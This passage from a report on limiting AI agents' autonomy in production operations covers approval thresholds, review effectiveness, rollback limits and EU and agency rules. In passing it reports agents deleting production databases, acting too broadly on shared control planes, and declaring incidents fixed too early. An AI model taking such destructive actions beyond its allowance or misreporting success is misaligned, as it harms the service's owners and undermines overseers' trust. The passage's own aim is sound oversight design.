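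An agent may not be able to tell whether there is anything to undo, for example if it charges a customer and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two small open models. Under normal conditions, the agents completed 83.5% of tasks. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases where they could otherwise do the task. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials.

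Attaching a unique key to each request lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. This removed all the duplicates on the three services that supported such keys but made no difference on most of the others, so whether the fix works depends more on the service than on the agent.

Corrupted records are harder to undo because people keep working after the mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file recovered the original text but erased what somebody else had added since. In another test, removing a table the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also deleted a row added later. Merging two versions of a file preserved both people's edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. *You Can't Have a Rollback Button* argues that a running web application has no old version to return to, only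 a current state that includes its databases.

This gets worse the longer a fault goes unnoticed. If a bad calculation has been changing customers' balances for ten days, restoring the last correct copy would erase ten days of genuine payments. Engineers would instead have to find the wrong records and repair them one at a time.

### What the checks leave for reviewers

Automated checks remove the easy faults first, so a reviewer's detection rate can fall even if the reviewer is just as careful. Suppose agents produce 100 faulty changes, 70 with conspicuous faults and 30 with obscure ones. Automated checks stop 60 of the conspicuous faults and none of the obscure ones. As in the earlier example of two reviewers, a reviewer notices 75% of conspicuous faults and 5% of obscure ones.

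| | Faulty changes the reviewer sees | Faults the reviewer notices | Faults that go live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 100 | 54 (54%) | 46 |
| With checks | 40 | 9 (22.5%) | 31 |

The checks make production safer but make each approval less valuable, because the reviewer now stops nine faults instead of 54. If the number of approval requests stays about the same, a fault would have to do six times as much harm to justify the same wait.

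A company that adds good checks should therefore change what it asks reviewers to do. Once a program blocks plans that destroy the orders database, the company could limit its approval requests to what the plan can't show, such as whether the snapshot is good, and send them to someone who can find out.

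## How much autonomy each kind of action can bear

A company can combine the rates from the earlier sections to estimate the harm it should expect from each change an agent makes:

*p* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*

As before, *p* is the chance that the change is wrong, *c* is the share of faults that automated checks catch, *d* is the share that reviewers then catch, and *L* is the average loss from a fault that both miss.

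Each of these has to be measured only on the changes that got through the step before. Take the earlier example of 100 faulty changes, 70 of them conspicuous and 30 obscure. Checks stop 60, and a reviewer working without checks would notice 54%. Multiplying the shares that each would miss gives 100 × 0.4 × 0.46, or about 18 faults that go live. The true number is 31, because most of the faults left after the checks are obscure and the reviewer notices only 22.5% of those left.

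The same applies to the loss. Suppose a conspicuous fault causes one hour of outage and an obscure one causes ten. The average is 3.7 hours over all 100 faults but 9.3 hours over the 31 that go live. A manager who multiplied the wrong averages would expect 68 hours of outage, but the actual total would be about 288.

### Reviewing ten changes instead of fifty

Reviewing fewer changes can let fewer faults through if reviewers get worse as requests pile up, as Turan's model assumes. In an invented example, agents propose 50 changes a day, ten of them high-risk. Five of the 50 are faulty, including four of the high-risk ones.

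| | Faults noticed | Faults that go live |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 50, noticing 30% of faults | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Review only the 10 high-risk changes, noticing 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Reviewers who read only ten of the 50 changes miss the one fault in the other 40, but they catch enough additional faults in those ten to find more overall than if they had read all 50.

More generally, let *s* be the share of faults in the group that people review. Selective review catches *s* times the detection rate for that group, and full review catches the detection rate under the full load. So selective review is better when

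*s* × (detection on the selected changes) > (detection on all changes)

In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. If reviewers noticed more than 48% of faults while reading all 50 changes, full review would be better. The result also depends on how well the company picks the risky changes. If it chose ten at random, they would contain a fifth of the faults on average, and selective review would catch 12%.

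Some faults do more damage than others, so *s* should be the high-risk group's share of the total loss. Suppose each of the four high-risk faults would cause 20 hours of outage and the fifth would cause one. The high-risk group then accounts for 80 of the 81 hours, and full review would need a detection rate above 59% to be better.

A classification mistake can reverse this. Suppose the fifth fault is the edit that encrypts the orders database, and somebody has labelled it a low-risk settings change. It would cause a loss equivalent to 200 hours, and the other four faults would cause losses of five hours each. Selective review now leaves an expected loss of 208 hours, compared with 154 if tired reviewers look at everything and have a 30% chance of noticing the database edit. This is another reason to sort changes by what the plan shows they will do.

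### The cost of waiting during an outage

Approval is worth having only if it prevents a loss greater than *W*, the loss caused by waiting. It can prevent an average loss of at most *L*, so it is never worthwhile when *L* is smaller than *W*, even if the agent is always wrong and the reviewer always notices. Comparing *L* with *W* is therefore a simple test for low-stakes actions that doesn't depend on the uncertain error rates.

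Some companies have little time to wait for human approval. Under European Union rules, clearing houses and securities depositories must plan to recover their critical functions within two hours of a disruption. A 15-minute approval would use an eighth of that time. In SREGym, the Stratus agent needed an average of 3.8 attempts when it started from a wrong diagnosis, so at 15 minutes per approval, approving each attempt would take nearly an hour.

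A team can avoid much of this delay by approving some repairs in advance. An engineer decides which repairs an agent can make, on which services and how many times, and the permission system enforces those limits during an outage. The engineer can't judge the particular incident beforehand, but has time to examine the repair properly, which is hard to do while a service is down.

### Limits for five kinds of action

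The limits below are a judgement based on the evidence so far, and the exact cut-offs matter less than the order.

| Action | What an agent can do alone | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read logs, measurements and configuration | Access to secrets and customer records, and sending data outside the company |
| Restarting one instance | Restart one of several copies, at most twice per incident | Further restarts, or restarting the only copy |
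| Rolling back a release | Undo the latest release of the failing service | Going back further, or undoing a release that changed stored data |
| Editing a shared control plane | Make adjustments within limits set in advance | All other edits |
| Deleting data or changing permissions | Clear temporary files on an approved list | All other deletions and permission changes |

**Reading.** Most reads can't damage the service, so asking for approval mainly adds delay. The larger danger is a leak, so once the agent has read data, it should have to ask before visiting an unapproved web page. In Waghmare and Sufi's replays, this rule added very few approvals.

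Giving the agent credentials that can't reach passwords protects them better than requiring approval to read them, because some developers often approve such requests without close review. A team that removes secrets and customer details from its logs could reasonably let the agent read more of those logs. Large searches can slow down a live database, so the agent should run them on a copy.

**Restarting one instance** causes 30 to 60 seconds of downtime in Microsoft's example. That is much shorter than a 15-minute wait for approval, so by the test above, approval isn't worth the delay, even though agents often choose a restart when the problem lies elsewhere. If other instances keep serving customers, the disruption is even smaller.

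The limit on attempts exists because small losses add up and because a restart can hide a fault and erase the evidence an engineer needs to find it. The agent should save the logs before a restart. It should also leave the incident open afterward, because agents in Incident-Arena often declared success too early. A team could allow more restarts if its records show that restarts usually fix the problem permanently.

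Stripe's automatic rollbacks show that a company can routinely roll back releases without asking anyone each time. But Stripe's software undoes a release that has just failed its checks, whereas an agent has to work out which release caused the problem. Restricting the agent to the latest release of the failing service removes most of that choice. Whoever approves a release can approve its rollback at the same time, so the agent doesn't have to wait for approval during an outage.

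Some releases change the format of stored data, and the old program may not be able to read the new format. The deployment system should mark those releases so that the agent can't roll them back alone. The older version also has to be sound, which it wasn't when Azure Front Door's faulty settings overwrote the "last known good" copy. Rehearsing rollbacks on a test system would justify letting the agent roll back further. After a rollback, the agent should wait, because a service can take several minutes to recover.

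Agents and reviewers are both weak at judging edits to a shared control plane. Agents in UnderSpecBench usually acted too broadly on these systems, and Cloudflare's reviewers approved the task that withdrew its customers' IP addresses. These edits therefore need a staged rollout with an automatic halt, in addition to approval.

Moving traffic away from a failing region may be the quickest way to end an outage, so waiting for approval can prolong it. A team could let the agent move up to a fifth of the traffic without approval, provided the other regions have spare capacity and the routing system enforces the limit. Anthropic already lets an agent adjust how many users get a new feature.

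Better verification would justify looser limits on agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that agents work well in software engineering because programs can check the output and errors appear quickly. Changes to network routes at Alibaba come close to this, because Hoyan simulates each one first. Changes to quotas and connection limits mostly don't, because their effects depend on how the company's own programs behave under load.

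**Deleting data or changing permissions.** This group includes Terraform replacements of databases. A mistake here can be permanent. Agents deleted production databases at Replit and PocketOS, and in DBA-Bench they were far worse than human administrators at repairing databases safely. An average loss understates the danger, because a company might survive a hundred one-hour outages but not the loss of all its customer records. The agent should prepare the change, and a person who runs the service should carry it out.

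Waiting usually does little harm, because deleting data seldom ends an outage. The main exception is a full disk, but even then the agent can enlarge the disk or delete files that are on the approved list.

Making deletions reversible would loosen this limit the most. With a 48-hour delay like Railway's, a wrong deletion causes an outage until somebody restores the data. Mistakes with permissions are harder to reverse, because nobody can undo a leak that happened while access was too wide. The engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* suggested starting with changes that only restrict access, which is sensible, though removing the wrong permission can stop a service. Temporary permissions that expire after one task also limit the damage.

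### How long a clean record has to be

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. How much proof a team needs depends on the action. If an agent has performed an action *n* times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. (This is the 95% upper limit, and it assumes that the attempts were independent and that future ones will be similar.)

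Suppose an agent proposes 40 restarts during a four-week trial, and all of them are correct. Up to about 7% of its restarts could still be wrong, which is tolerable for restarts. To be confident that at most one deletion in 10,000 destroys something it needs, the company would have to see 30,000 deletions without a failure. Few teams will ever have such a record, so they should rely on making deletions reversible. Changing the model also weakens the old record, because the new model may fail differently.

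Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing agents' actions. The survey also suggests that companies shouldn't leave limits on agents' autonomy to individual engineers. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. The difference between activities might be larger for restarts and deletions, which the survey didn't compare. Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, so a company rule requiring this would probably meet little resistance.

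### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. According to Bengio and colleagues, people must be able to disregard and override such a system's output. This is a looser requirement than approving every action in advance.

The requirements for this category will not apply until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026. Systems in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

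Most of the agents discussed here will probably fall outside the high-risk category. The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. In draft guidelines, the European Commission cites a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as a high-risk system, but says that tools for managing trouble tickets, optimising a network or predicting its load have no direct safety function.

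Under the draft, an agent is high-risk only if a government has also designated its operator as a critical entity, according to the law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026), so the same agent could be high-risk at one company and not at another. An agent that manages the servers behind an ambulance dispatch service is harder to classify than a ticket system, and the Commission's examples don't settle whether it is high-risk.

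The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The draft predates the July regulation, which changed the definition of a safety component, so the final version may differ.

Financial firms already face stricter rules under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (also abbreviated DORA, but unrelated to the research programme). For all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings, firms must keep the people or departments that approve a change independent of those that request and carry it out. They must also plan how to abort a change or recover from a failed one.

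The rules let firms assess and approve emergency changes after making them, so an agent could roll back a bank's failing release at 3 a.m. and have somebody review it in the morning, provided the bank's emergency procedures allow this and include adequate safeguards. The rules require independent "functions" but don't specify whether a second agent could be one. Firms must also be able to identify who performed each action, so a bank should be wary of letting an agent work under an engineer's name, as LaunchDarkly's agents do.

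### What national security agencies advise

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). This non-binding guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to classify the agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which are much the same quantities as in the expected-harm calculation.

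The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. Their examples are system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. They also say that:

- the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not
- agents should not be able to change their own privileges
- a person should review any request to delete logs or audit records
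- for actions with moderate stakes, several agents can approve instead of a person

The last recommendation is the most doubtful, because agents built on similar models may miss the same faults.

It isn't clear whether restarting one of five copies of a program counts as a system reset. If it does, the agencies would require approval for an action where waiting usually does more harm than a mistake. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks could rule out most repairs to important services, no matter who approves them. A company that followed it strictly would use agents to investigate test systems and minor services but keep them away from its payment system.

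Singapore's government framework fits better with letting agents make some repairs. Bengio and colleagues list its four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Under those rules, an agent could restart a payment server without asking, but would need approval before restarting it for the tenth time.
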